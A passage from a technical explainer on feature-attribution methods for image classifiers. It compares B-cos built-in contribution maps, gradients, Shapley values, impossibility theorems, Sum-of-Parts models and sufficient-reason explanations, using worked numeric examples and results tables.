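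The grid in the map is therefore accurate, because the network does weight the pixels in this pattern. Blurring the finished map would hide the grid, but the map would then no longer show the contributions that the network computed, so the researchers changed the network instead. They let each of these convolutions compute an output at every position and added a separate step that removes fine detail as it shrinks the result. One version of this step, BlurPool, blurs the result, and the other, ASAP, cuts out high frequencies.

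Both versions removed the visible grid, but measurements against boxes that radiologists had drawn gave a mixed picture. These are the results for a B-cos ResNet-50 on pneumonia:

| Network | Accuracy | Positive contributions inside the boxes | Overlap of highlighted area with the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos | 80.5% | 24.1% | 4.7% |
| With BlurPool | 79.2% | 20.1% | 10.6% |
| With ASAP | 79.9% | 21.1% | 9.6% |

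The overlap counts only pixels whose contribution is at least half the maximum. In a grid pattern, these pixels are probably scattered and cover little of a box. That would explain why the overlap doubled even though a smaller share of the positive contributions fell inside the boxes. With ConvNeXt-base, another convolutional design, both measures improved, but the overlap reached only about 2%.

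On a second dataset with 14 kinds of finding, removing the grid from the ResNet-50 reduced its mean average precision, a measure of how well it ranks images for each finding, from 53.5% to below 48%. The paper describes the cleaner maps as suitable for clinical use, based on box measurements and example images. It reports no test with doctors.

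## Why many different contribution maps add up to the same output

The contributions in a B-cos network add up exactly to the class score, but so do many other sets of numbers. Some of these come from well-known explanation methods and imply that different pixels matter. A single B-cos unit with two pixels is enough to show this.

### One unit with three exact maps

Suppose a unit has B = 2 and the weight vector (1, 0), and pixels a and b have the values 3 and 4. The dot product is 3 and the input vector has length 5, so the cosine is 0.6 and the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The effective weights are 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0.6, 0), so pixel a contributes 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and pixel b contributes 0.

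If we delete b by setting it to zero, the input becomes (3, 0), which points along the weight vector, so the cosine rises to 1 and the output to 3. Pixel b had lowered the output by 1.2, although its contribution was zero.

The reason is the cosine factor. The unit always multiplies b by zero, so b adds nothing to the weighted sum. But b makes the input vector longer, and the cosine is the dot product divided by that length. In the pseudocode that Böhle and colleagues give for a convolution, the length covers every value in the unit's window, so any pixel in the window can change the weights on the others, even if its own weight is zero.

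The gradient does reflect this effect. For positive a, the output is a²/r, where r = √(a² + b²) is the length of the input. Its derivatives at (3, 4) are

∂f/∂a = 2a/r − a³/r³ = 1.2 − 0.216 = 0.984

∂f/∂b = −a²b/r³ = −0.288

Multiplying each pixel by its derivative gives contributions of 2.952 and −1.152, which again add up to 1.8. Doubling both pixels doubles the output, so the argument about bias-free networks also applies, and integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives the same two contributions.

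Shapley values are a third way to divide the output. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for dividing the gains of a group among its members. Starting from the baseline, we add the pixels one at a time and record how much each one changes the output. A pixel's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. If a comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 3, and b then lowers it to 1.8. If b comes first, the output stays at 0, and a then raises it to 1.8. The averages are (3 + 1.8)/2 = 2.4 for a and (−1.2 + 0)/2 = −0.6 for b. In every order, the changes add up to the full output minus the baseline output, so the averages do too. For N pixels, the formula is

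φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (N − 1 − |S|)! / N! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

Here S runs over all sets of pixels that do not include i, |S| is the number of pixels in S, and v(S) is the output when all pixels outside S are at the baseline. The fraction is the share of pixel orderings in which exactly the pixels in S come before i. The number of sets doubles with every added pixel, so researchers can usually only estimate Shapley values for images, for example with SHAP.

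| Method | Pixel a | Pixel b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in contributions | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Input times gradient | 2.952 | −1.152 | 1.8 |
| Shapley values, zero baseline | 2.4 | −0.6 | 1.8 |
| Deletion effects, one pixel at a time | 1.8 | −1.2 | 0.6 |

No exact sum could match both deletion effects, because they add up to 0.6 and the output is 1.8.

### How much the sum leaves open

The three maps correspond to the weights (0.6, 0), (0.984, −0.288) and (0.8, −0.15). Any two of these differ by a multiple of (4, −3), which is at right angles to the input (3, 4). This holds in general. If uᵀx = 0, then

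(w + u)ᵀx = wᵀx

so adding u to the weights changes the map but not the sum. An image 224 pixels wide and high has 50,176 pixels. If none of them has only zero values, we could choose the contributions of all but one at will and still get the right total by adjusting the last.

A check that the contributions add up therefore tests only the arithmetic. *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions for tropical cyclone intensity* (2026) applies integrated gradients to language models that read forecasters' discussions, and accepts a map only if its sum is close enough to the change in output from the baseline. Of 39 maps, 33 passed. The paper states that passing does not establish that any individual phrase is valid causal or meteorological evidence. Full stops at the ends of sentences sometimes received large contributions.

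Requirements on how a method treats all models, not just one, can narrow the choice. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* combines completeness with two other common axioms. Sensitivity requires that a feature that never affects the output gets zero. Linearity requires that the contributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their contributions. For smooth models, the contributions from any method that satisfies all three axioms equal a gradient times the difference between input and baseline, plus a remainder. If the contributions also change only gradually as the model changes, the remainder is at most proportional to the model's greatest curvature times the number of features. All such methods therefore agree on linear models, but the bound allows large differences for a strongly curved model with thousands of input pixels.

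Sensitivity also allows a feature that affects the output to get a contribution of zero. In the two-pixel unit, b always gets zero, even though changing it changes the output whenever a is not zero.

For a B-cos unit with a positive dot product, we can calculate exactly how far the built-in weights are from the gradient:

gradient − built-in weights = (B − 1) · cos^(B−1) · (ŵ − cos · x/‖x‖)

The last bracket is the part of the weight vector ŵ at right angles to the input. It is zero when the two are perfectly aligned, so both maps are then the same. With the weights (0.6, 0.8), for example, the input (3, 4) gives an output of 5, and both methods assign 1.8 to a and 3.2 to b. The Shapley values, 1.76 and 3.24, are close to these. Good alignment therefore reduces the disagreement between maps, at least within one unit. The contributions still differ from the deletion effects, which are 2.44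 and 3.92 here, because deleting either pixel also reduces the alignment.

### Pixels that switch a unit off

Pixels can also suppress evidence in an ordinary ReLU network without getting a negative contribution. If a unit computes ReLU(a − b) for pixels a = 1 and b = 2, it outputs 0 and both pixels get a contribution of 0. Deleting b raises the output to 1, so b was cancelling all the evidence from a despite its contribution of 0.

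Pixel b gets a negative contribution as long as its value is below the other pixel's. At b = 0.99, the contributions are 1 and −0.99 and the output is 0.01. At b = 1.01, both contributions are 0. The output changes by only 0.01, while b's contribution jumps from −0.99 to 0.

Integrated gradients from a zero baseline does not solve this problem, because the unit is off at every point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 2), so the average gradient is zero. The Shapley values, 0.5 for a and −0.5 for b, do show the conflict, because one of the two orders adds a while b is still absent.

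### How the dependence spreads with depth

The weight on a pixel is a sum over all the routes by which the pixel reaches the score, and each route passes through several units. Each unit multiplies the signal by a factor that depends on all of that unit's inputs. To extend the two-pixel example, suppose a second unit, also with weights (1, 0), receives two other pixels, c = 2.4 and d = 0, and outputs 2.4. A final unit with weights (1, 0) receives the values 1.8 and 2.4, which form a vector of length 3. The cosine between this vector and the weights is 0.6, so the score is 1.8 × 0.6 = 1.08, and all of it is attributed to pixel a.

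If c were zero, the final cosine would be 1 and the score would be 1.8. Pixel c therefore reduces a's contribution from 1.8 to 1.08, while its own contribution is zero. It does this even though no unit in the first layer takes both pixels as input.

In a convolutional network, the receptive field grows with each 3 × 3 layer, and so does the number of pixels that can change a given pixel's weight.

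Some layers, such as attention, make the weights depend on the whole image at once. A normalisation layer that divides each value by the standard deviation over all positions also does this. Suppose the values at four positions are 2, −2, 0 and 0. Their standard deviation is 1.41, so the layer multiplies each value by 0.71. If the last two values change to 4 and −4, the standard deviation rises to 3.16 and the multiplier falls to 0.32. The first value's contribution drops by more than half, although the value is still 2. Batch normalisation does not have this effect after training.

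### Are the weights that the network applied special?

Supporters of built-in maps can reply that other maps that add up exactly to the output are irrelevant, because the network did not use those weights. In 2022, Böhle and colleagues called W(x) the "actual linear transformation matrix that the model effectively applies to the input".

This defence has some force. Unlike Shapley values and integrated gradients, W(x) does not depend on the choice of baseline or on how the network responds to inputs other than x. In the two-pixel unit, the software does compute a dot product of 3 and multiply it by 0.6.

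However, what counts as a weight is partly a matter of choice. Böhle and colleagues write the size of a B-cos unit's output both as |ŵᵀx| · |cos|^(B−1) and as ‖x‖ · |cos|^B. The built-in map comes from freezing the cosine in the first form. We could instead freeze it in the second form and write the length of the input as a weighted sum, ‖x‖ = (x/‖x‖)ᵀx. The weights at (3, 4) are then 0.36 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.216, 0.288), and the contributions are 0.648 and 1.152. These also add up to 1.8, but now b contributes more than a. The pseudocode supports the usual choice, since it computes the dot product and then rescales it. But it also computes the length from both pixels, and in the built-in map this step is part of the weight.

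Other layers require the same kind of decision. In their 2023 paper, Böhle and colleagues describe dividing by the variance as highly non-linear but count it as part of the weight. They also count the comparison of queries and keys in attention as part of the weight.

The choice of which part to treat as the weight matters most when a network multiplies two parts of its input. Suppose the score is a × b, which is 12 when a = 3 and b = 4. If we treat b as the weight and a as the input, a contributes 12 and b contributes 0. If we treat a as the weight instead, b contributes all 12. Two networks could each use a different one of these readings and still give the same score for every image.

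This conflicts with the axiom, restated in *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024), that models that behave the same way should get the same attributions, even if their layers or activation functions differ. Shapley values satisfy it because they depend only on the model's outputs. A supporter of built-in maps could consistently reject the axiom, arguing that a map of the mechanism should change when the mechanism does. But the mechanism of the two-pixel unit includes the step in which b lowers the cosine, and the map leaves this step out. The defence therefore justifies the claim that b added nothing, given the weights the network arrived at, but not the claim that b had no effect.

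Another argument for the built-in map is alignment. According to *B-cos GNNs*, the weights of a B-cos network show which directions in the input it has learned to respond to, so the map has meaning beyond the exact sum. The 2022 experiments partly support this. On the same B-cos networks, the built-in maps located objects in the grid test better than every post-hoc method, including input times gradient. These networks have no biases or normalisation layers, so input times gradient also adds up exactly to their scores, and the exact sum cannot explain why the built-in maps did better. However, the grid test measures whether a map finds the right object, which doesn't show whether it predicts what happens when a pixel changes.

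### What complete and linear attributions cannot tell us

The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns small changes to a feature. A user sees the feature's attribution and wants to know, for example, whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the output. The theorem has four premises:

- The method is complete, so the attributions add up to the output minus the average output over a set of baseline inputs.
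- The method is linear in a special sense. If the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.
- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and some of the baseline values lie outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

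A model with a single feature z shows how the proof works. Suppose z = 1 and the baseline is 0. Completeness then fixes the attribution at f(1) − f(0). This is 0 for f(z) = |z − 0.5|, f(z) = −|z − 0.5| and any constant function, because each has the same output at 0 and 1. But a small increase in z raises the output of the first function, lowers the output of the second and has no effect on the third. A user who sees only the attribution cannot tell which of the three models it came from.

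The paper proves that for any attribution and any behaviour near the input, one can construct a model that has both. Suppose a user applies some rule to the attribution to decide which of two behaviours the model has. In the worst case over models, the rule's chance of being right when the first behaviour is true and its chance of being right when the second is true add up to at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.

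The theorem does not apply to the gradient, because the gradient does not depend on a distant baseline. For small enough changes, it correctly shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. In the image experiments, however, the gradient did no better than the complete methods. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of three image datasets and changed individual pixels by up to 10% of their range in each direction. SHAP, integrated gradients, the gradient and two other local methods were all close to random guessing when used to infer the effects of these changes. Completeness therefore can't be the only reason for the failures on images. On tabular data, the simpler methods sometimes did much better than chance, and the researchers suspect that the models trained on that data were also simpler.

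Built-in maps may not meet the theorem's premises. The theorem assumes that the attribution depends only on the function the model computes, while a built-in map also depends on how the network computes it. A B-cos map is complete only relative to an input of all zeros. Bias-free networks such as the X-DNNs may also be too restricted for the proof. Halving the input halves their output, so a network that depends on only one feature must be linear for positive values of that feature and cannot compute |z − 0.5|.

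The same problem can still arise in B-cos networks, because they encode each colour value r together with 1 − r. For example, one B-cos unit with B = 2 might have the weights (1, 0) on these two values, and another the weights (0, 1). At r = 0.5, both units output 0.354, all of it contributed by this one pixel, so their contribution maps are identical. If r rises to 0.6, however, the first unit's output grows to 0.50 and the second's falls to 0.22. The separate contributions of r and 1 − r would distinguish the units, but a map with one number per pixel adds them together.

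In patch-voting networks, the problem occurs within each patch, because a patch's high score does not show whether brightening one of its pixels would raise or lower that score.

### Equally good models with different maps

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves a theorem that sounds similar but concerns several models at once. If some features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete. A ranking is faithful if it follows the attributions of a given model, stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce, and complete if it decides which of any two features is more important. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to contributions adding up to the output.

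The proof is short. Suppose two neighbouring pixels, a and b, are almost always equally bright. One network computes its score as 2a and another as 2b, and both are equally accurate. When both pixels equal 1, a and b contribute 2 and 0 in the first network, and 0 and 2 in the second. Any ranking that puts one pixel above the other is therefore wrong for one of the networks. The theorem requires only that training can produce models that rank the features in opposite orders. The researchers also verified the proof in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

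Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable feature rankings in 68% of them. To fix this, they train many models, average the absolute SHAP values of each feature, and accept ties between features that the models use interchangeably.

A single network's contribution map can still describe that network correctly, as each map in the example does. The ranking fails only as a statement about both networks. The theorem matters when someone uses one network's map to draw conclusions about the subject itself, such as which part of a lung shows a disease, because a retrained network might rely on a different part. If several networks' class scores are averaged, and their contribution maps are averaged in the same way, the averaged map adds up exactly to the averaged score, but it describes the group rather than any one network.

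Caraker and colleagues also misstate the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues. They describe it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

### Training a network so that its contributions are Shapley values

Since many maps add up to the same score, researchers can choose the map they want in advance and train the network to produce it. *Enhancing Interpretability for Vision Models via Shapley Value Optimization* (Fan, Yang and Ma, 2026) does this with Shapley values. Its network divides an image into 196 patches and produces one number per patch for each class. The class score is defined as the sum of these numbers, so they always add up to it exactly. The network mixes information between patches, so each patch's number can also depend on the other patches.

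The training makes use of an earlier result that Shapley values are the solution to a least-squares problem. For each image, the method selects a random set S of patches and runs the network a second time on those patches alone. It then adds a penalty to the usual classification loss:

( v(S) − Σ_{i in S} φ_i )²

v(S) is the class score for the partial image, and φ_i is the contribution of patch i in the full image. The contributions should therefore predict the score when only some patches are present. The method selects very small and very large sets of patches most often, with the frequencies for which Shapley values give the smallest average error. The transformer version leaves out the missing patches, while the convolutional version replaces them with zeros.

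The two-pixel unit shows how the penalty favors Shapley values. The unit's output is 3 for a alone and 0 for b alone. The Shapley values predict 2.4 and −0.6, so their squared errors add up to 0.72, compared with 1.44 for the built-in contributions and 1.33 for input times gradient. Some error remains because a and b interact. The penalty can reach zero for every set only if the score is a sum of separate patch effects. Since the same network produces both the full and the partial scores, training may reduce the penalty partly by making the patches interact less.

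Earlier methods trained a separate network to estimate Shapley values quickly. According to Fan and colleagues, these methods also trained a substitute classifier to handle partial images, so they explained the substitute rather than the original classifier. The new method needs no substitute because the classifier is itself trained on partial images.

The table compares results on ImageNet. SaCo measures how well the contributions of pixel groups agree with the effect of altering those groups, and higher scores are better. HarsanyiNet is an earlier network designed to compute its own Shapley values in a single pass.

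| Model | Top-1 accuracy | SaCo |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley-trained ViT-B | 76.8% | 0.520 |
| Shapley-trained ResNet-50 | 76.3% | 0.519 |
| HarsanyiNet | 67.1% | 0.515 |
| BagNet | 63.5% | 0.512 |
| Converted B-cos ResNet-50 | 76.5% | 0.421 |
| X-DNN | 72.9% | 0.270 |

The conventional ViT-B and ResNet-50 reached 75.0% and 75.3% accuracy. The Shapley-trained versions started from pre-trained weights and received further training, which may explain their higher accuracy. The best post-hoc method, applied to the conventional ViT-B, scored 0.483 on SaCo.

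The Shapley-trained networks match the agreement that BagNet achieves by keeping its patches separate, and they are about 13 percentage points more accurate. Their advantage over B-cos networks is less surprising, because they were trained on images with missing patches and the B-cos networks were not. The method also worked for CLIP. The Shapley-trained version found the right image for a caption 42.1% of the time, compared with 42.2% for the original model, and its maps did better than those of a version converted to B-cos in tests that deleted or inserted pixels.

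The contributions sum exactly to the output for every image, but training only brings them close to the Shapley values. If training succeeded perfectly, the contributions would be complete and linear in the sense of Bilodeau and colleagues. They would summarise how the score depends on whether whole patches are present or absent, but slightly changing the brightness of a patch with zero contribution could still change the score.

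## Features that matter only together, and models that add up groups

Suppose a class score is the product of two features, f = ab, and both features equal 1. If we start from a blank input, where both are 0, inserting either feature alone gives a score of 0 and inserting both gives 1. Call the contributions α_a and α_b. As predictions of the three insertions, they are wrong by

|α_a|, |α_b| and |1 − α_a − α_b|

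Without the absolute value bars, these three terms add up to 1, so the errors total at least 1 whatever contributions we choose. The Shapley values, 0.5 and 0.5, are wrong by 0.5 for each single insertion. A built-in map gives the whole score to a if the network treats b as the weight, and this is wrong by 1 when only a is present. But if we give a contribution of 1 to the pair, and count it only when both features are present, there is no error.

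We can write any score as a sum of contributions from sets of features. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) uses the Harsanyi dividend, which measures what a set of features adds beyond all the smaller sets inside it. The score of any partly masked input equals the score of the blank input plus the dividends of all sets with no masked features. In the two-pixel B-cos unit above, a alone gives 3, b alone gives 0 and both give 1.8, so the dividends are 3 for a, 0 for b and −1.2 for the pair. Shapley values divide each dividend equally among the members of its set, which gives the 2.4 and −0.6 found earlier.

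The drawback is that n pixels can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 dividends, one for each set. The brightest-pixel classifier has dividends of 2, 9 and 5 for its single pixels, −2, −2 and −5 for the pairs, and 2 for all three together. These add up to 9, and none of the seven is zero. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) cites a proof that a few dividends are enough to approximate a network's output on every masked version of an input. The proof assumes that the output has no high-order derivatives, which excludes a product of 20 features. It also assumes that the network works well on masked inputs and that its confidence does not drop much when features are missing.

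*H-Sets* (2026), a post-hoc method, searches for the important groups directly. It first finds pairs of pixels with a large second derivative, which measures how much changing one pixel alters the effect of the other. It then merges the pairs into larger groups, using a separate segmentation model to keep each group in one coherent region.

### How large the errors must be

You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts Models*, extended the argument about ab to larger numbers of features, and revised it for the 2025 version of the paper. They define the insertion error for a set S of features as

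| f(x_S) − f(0) − Σ α_i |

Here x_S is the input with everything outside S set to zero, and α_i is the contribution of group i to the score of the full input x. The sum covers only the groups that lie entirely inside S. In a per-feature model, each group is a single feature. The total insertion error adds up the errors for every possible S. The deletion error is similar, but compares the drop in the score with the contributions of all groups that lose at least one feature.

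For a product of d features that all equal 1, we can work out the smallest possible totals for a per-feature model:

| Features | Possible sets | Insertion error, any contributions | Insertion error, exact sum | Deletion error, any contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 | 511 | 251 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1 | 524,287 | 184,755 |

If every contribution is zero, the total insertion error is 1, because only the full set of features has a nonzero score. But these contributions do not add up to that score, which is 1. If the contributions must add up to 1, the total error is at least 2^(d−1) − 1, because each of the d features belongs to 2^(d−1) − 1 incomplete sets, all of which score zero. For 20 features, that is an average error of about 0.5 per set.

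When d is even, giving each of the d features a contribution of 2/d minimizes the total deletion error. That minimum is one less than the number of ways to choose half the features, or about 185,000 for 20 features. You et al. computed the minimum for 2 to 20 features and fitted an exponential curve to the results. They conjecture that the exponential growth continues beyond 20 features, and the formula shows that it does for products.

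The paper's insertion theorem concerns a sum of two products that share some features. The smallest case is ab + bc. With all three features equal to 1, the best contributions are 0, 1 and 0, and the total error is 2. The paper again computes the minimum total error for up to 20 features, and the fitted curve grows by a factor of e^0.198, or about 22%, with each added feature.

The total error grows with the number of features, but the number of sets doubles with each added feature, so the average error per set can still be small. For 18 features, setting all contributions to zero gives a total error of 128 over 262,144 sets, an average of about 0.0005. The conclusion is much stronger if we also require the contributions to add up exactly to the model's output, as the table shows for products.

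Groups remove the error if they match the terms of the score. For ab + bc, the groups {a, b} and {b, c}, with contributions of 1 each, correctly predict the effect of every insertion and deletion. You et al. prove the same for any polynomial, with one group for each distinct set of features that are multiplied together. This may require many groups. When each pixel is either present or absent, the brightest-pixel classifier is also a polynomial, and with three pixels it needs all seven possible groups.

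The proof does not depend on correlation in the data, although You et al. attribute the problem to "correlated features". The errors would be the same if a and b were statistically independent. Unlike the theorem of Bilodeau et al., the result concerns features that disappear completely, and a single product is enough to cause errors.

### Whether the bound limits accuracy

The proof does not show that the bound limits how well per-feature models can perform, though You and colleagues describe it that way. In their 2025 abstract, they argue that group-based networks "can achieve zero error and thus high performance", and a poster of theirs has the heading "Per-feature SANNs fail fundamentally". (SANN stands for self-attributing neural network, their term for a model that adds up contributions.)

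Under their definition, a per-feature network's coefficients can depend on the whole input, so the network can compute ab exactly by using b as the coefficient of a. At a = b = 1, a contributes 1 and b contributes 0. If we delete b, the network recalculates a's contribution as 0, which gives the correct score. Its total insertion error is still 1, because the insertion error compares the contributions from before the deletion with the score after it.

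For a product, contributions of zero have the lowest possible insertion error, but a network that sums these contributions would output 0 for the full input, where the correct score is 1.

The bound limits accuracy if each contribution depends only on its own part of the input. A neural additive model computes β + f₁(a) + f₂(b), so its outputs for (1, 1) and (0, 0) must have the same sum as its outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the target is the product ab, the correct sums are 1 and 0, so the model's absolute errors on the four inputs total at least 1. BagNets have the same limitation for distant patches. B-cos networks do not have this limitation, and some are almost as accurate as conventional networks. The 2023 version of the paper presented the bound as a limit on explanations, which is closer to what the proof shows.

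### The Sum-of-Parts model

The remedy that You and colleagues propose is a model called Sum-of-Parts, which learns its groups during training. It starts from a trained network, the backbone, whose weights stay fixed. For ImageNet this is a ViT-B/16, which divides each image into 196 patches. The model computes a class score in four steps:

1. A group generator processes the whole image and produces 20 masks. It consists of a copy of most of the backbone, which training can adjust, followed by an attention layer. Each mask keeps the 20% of patches with the highest attention, about 39 patches, and blacks out the rest.
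2. The backbone processes each of the 20 masked images separately and gives each a score for every class.
3. A group selector compares the backbone's features for each masked image with the class and assigns the group a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, and many are exactly zero.
4. The class score is the sum of the groups' scores multiplied by their weights.

The selector uses sparsemax instead of softmax so that some weights can be exactly zero. For raw values of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, softmax gives weights of 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18, while sparsemax gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0. If the three groups score 10, 5 and 8 for "cat", they contribute 6, 2 and 0, and the class score is 8.

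A patch can belong to several groups. A group can also contain patches from opposite sides of the image, which lets the model use the long-range relations that a BagNet misses. Each group's score before weighting is easy to check, because it is the backbone's output for the masked image. But the masks and weights depend on the whole image, so a group's contribution can depend on pixels outside the group.

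You et al. tested the model on one image per class from ImageNet-S, a part of ImageNet with outlines of the objects. They compared it with several models that also predict from selected parts of the image. Some of these use post-hoc methods to select the parts. For SHAP, for example, they gave the backbone only the 20% of the image with the highest attributions. FRESH does the same with the backbone's own attention.

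| Model | Error rate | Insertion score (higher is better) | Deletion score (lower is better) | Passes through the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-of-Parts | 0.267 | 0.930 | 0.109 | 20 |
| SHAP, top 20% | 0.306 | 0.878 | 0.421 | 20 |
| BagNet | 0.501 | 0.626 | 0.595 | 1 |
| FRESH | 0.537 | 0.759 | 0.417 | 1 |
| X-DNN | 0.871 | 0.251 | 0.210 | 1 |
| B-cos, top 20% | 0.954 | 0.308 | 0.339 | 1 |

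The backbone had an error rate of 0.097 on whole images, so Sum-of-Parts makes almost three times as many mistakes as the network it is built from. The 2023 version lost much less accuracy, scoring 88.8% compared with 91.6% for its backbone, but its masks could keep part of a patch's brightness. The 2025 paper rejects such masks because information leaks through patches that are almost completely dark.

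The insertion and deletion tests enlarge or shrink the groups in steps of 10% of the image. At each step, the researchers divided the predicted class's probability by its probability for the model's normal input, then averaged these values over the steps. In the deletion test, they set the value to 1, the worst result, whenever the model's prediction was wrong, so the deletion score partly measures accuracy, which favours Sum-of-Parts. The insertion results also depend on the baseline. With random colours instead of black, BagNet's insertion score rose to 0.878, and SHAP, at 0.909, was level with Sum-of-Parts at 0.910.

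The 20 passes require a lot of computation, although 5 groups performed about as well as 20. With 2 groups, the error rate was 6 percentage points higher than with 5.

### What the B-cos row measures

You et al. found an error rate of 0.954 when they gave a B-cos vision transformer images containing only the 20% of features with the largest contributions. The error rate is much lower on whole images, where even the smaller B-cos ViT-S classifies 69.2% of ImageNet correctly.

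The test measures both whether the selected parts contain enough evidence for the class and whether the network can handle an image that is 80% black. A B-cos network has particular difficulty with such images because in its six-channel encoding a black pixel carries as much signal as a white one. Sum-of-Parts is less affected because its generator and selector learned from masked images, and You and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ordinary vision transformers usually keep their predictions when some patches are missing.

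The rows for BagNet and X-DNN probably reflect a similar restriction, since both networks make far fewer errors on whole images. The comparison shows that Sum-of-Parts is better at classifying images from small parts, but not that it is more accurate than a B-cos network or an X-DNN that sees the whole image.

The paper's fidelity score for B-cos is harder to explain. Fidelity is measured by comparing the model's probabilities with those calculated from the summed contributions, where 0 means perfect agreement. A model whose contributions add up exactly to its class scores, as they do in B-cos, should score 0, but the paper reports 13.4 for B-cos. The test must have used some other version of the contribution map, perhaps one rescaled for display.

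### What the groups leave unexplained

A Sum-of-Parts explanation might attribute 6 points of the "cat" score to one group and 2 to another. Each group contains about 10,000 pixels, roughly nine times as many as a 33×33-pixel BagNet patch, and the backbone combines those pixels as any other transformer would. If a group contains an ear, a paw and part of a sofa, its score does not show whether the sofa mattered. The model gains accuracy over patch voting by doing more of its computation within groups, and the explanation does not cover that computation.

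The sum also leaves out the computation that chooses the groups. The generator is almost as large as the backbone and sees the whole image, so it could in principle recognise a cat and then pick patches that the backbone will classify as a cat. You et al. checked for this by testing whether the masks alone reveal the class.

The zero-error theorem does not apply to the trained model either. It requires groups that match the interactions in the score, but the training objective rewards correct classification whether or not the groups match. The theorem also assumes that a group contributes nothing until all its features are present, but the backbone usually gives an incomplete group a nonzero score.

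The groups often correspond to recognisable objects. Their average overlap with the object outlines in ImageNet-S was 0.630, compared with 0.511 for the next best method. In a human test, three people saw each of 100 images with the explanations for four classes and guessed which class the model had predicted. Most methods gave similar results, and the uncertainty was too large to tell which was best.

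You et al. also applied the model to simulated maps of how matter is distributed in the universe. A network had learned to use these maps to estimate the average density of matter and how unevenly it is spread. Groups covering voids, large regions with little matter, received on average 50.7% of the weight for the density and 41.5% for the unevenness. Dense clusters received 34.0% and 28.5%. This agrees with earlier work that found that voids were the most important feature in maps with little noise. The weights describe how this model divides up its estimate, and another set of groups could divide it differently.

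### Explaining a prediction by a sufficient subset

Another approach is to identify which features are enough to guarantee the prediction, without dividing the score among them. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) calls such a set a sufficient reason. If a classifier outputs "cat" whenever ab is at least 0.5, the sufficient reason at a = b = 1 is the pair, and there is no need to split the credit between a and b.

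A prediction can have several sufficient reasons. Suppose the brightest-pixel classifier answers "cat" when its score is above 4. The second pixel alone guarantees a score of at least 9, and the third alone guarantees at least 5, so either is enough for "cat". An explanation that names only one of them is correct but doesn't show that the other is also sufficient.

What counts as sufficient depends on what happens to the other features. Bassan and colleagues distinguish three cases:

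- A baseline sufficient reason preserves the prediction when a fixed baseline replaces all other features.
- A probabilistic one preserves it with high probability when the others take random values.
- A robust one preserves it for every change to the others within a given range.

The paper proves that finding the smallest sufficient reason for a ReLU network is NP-complete in the baseline case and probably harder in the other two. Finding a set close to the smallest size is also intractable in general.

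Bassan and colleagues therefore train the network to output a sufficient reason together with its prediction. A second output gives each feature a value between 0 and 1, and the features with values of at least 0.5 form the sufficient reason. During training, the network processes the image a second time with the other features altered. One penalty grows if the prediction changes, and another grows with the number of features in the sufficient reason.

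On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained in this way selected 0.46% of the input on average. That selection was sufficient, in the robust sense, for 80.9% of test images, and accuracy fell by 4.7%. The best post-hoc method by this measure was sufficient for 90.9% of images, but it selected 79% of the input and took more than four minutes per image, compared with about a ten-thousandth of a second for the trained network.

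The sets are tiny largely because of the robust definition. The test changed the other values by at most 0.12, so most of the photograph remained recognisable. On handwritten digits, robust training selected 1.4% of the pixels, while training with a zero baseline selected 23.7%. A set of 0.46% of the pixels is therefore enough to protect the prediction against slight changes to the rest, but this does not show that the network could recognise the object from those pixels alone.

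This kind of explanation is built into the model, but it isn't guaranteed to hold for any particular image, since about one in five of the ImageNet sets failed the test. A B-cos network's sum is exact for every image, but it doesn't show which pixels would be enough to keep the prediction.

Additive models sometimes allow both an exact sum and a guaranteed sufficient reason. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies models that add up a separate term for each group of features, with no coefficients that depend on the whole input. Earlier work had shown how to find the smallest robust sufficient reason when every group is a single feature, as in a neural additive model. The number of checks this takes is proportional to the number of features. In each check, a verification program tries to prove that a network's output stays within certain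 limits.

Refaeli and colleagues prove that groups remove this advantage. Even if each group is limited to a small fixed number of features, finding the smallest sufficient reason can be as hard as in an unrestricted network. The difficulty comes from features that several groups share. In the paper's example, a feature that can be 0 or 1 belongs to two groups. Their terms are −2 and 3 when the feature is 0, and 3 and −2 when it is 1, so the score is 1 either way and the prediction does not change. If we took the minimum of each term separately, we would expect a score as low as −4. We have to consider overlapping groups together, and long chains of them can link all the features.

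If each chain of overlaps links only a few features, the problem becomes manageable again. Refaeli and colleagues tested this on nine tabular datasets. On a credit-scoring dataset, their method found sufficient reasons that used 21.1% of the features on average, compared with 55.2% and 62.3% for two methods that remove features one at a time. On a bicycle-rental dataset, raising the maximum group size from two features to four increased accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0%, but the search became much harder and did not always finish.

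## When the weights or masks carry the answer themselves

In many of the models above, a network that sees the whole image computes the weights in the sum or chooses which parts of the image count. This network can work out the class while computing the weights or masks, in which case the sum only passes the answer on.

### Self-explaining neural networks

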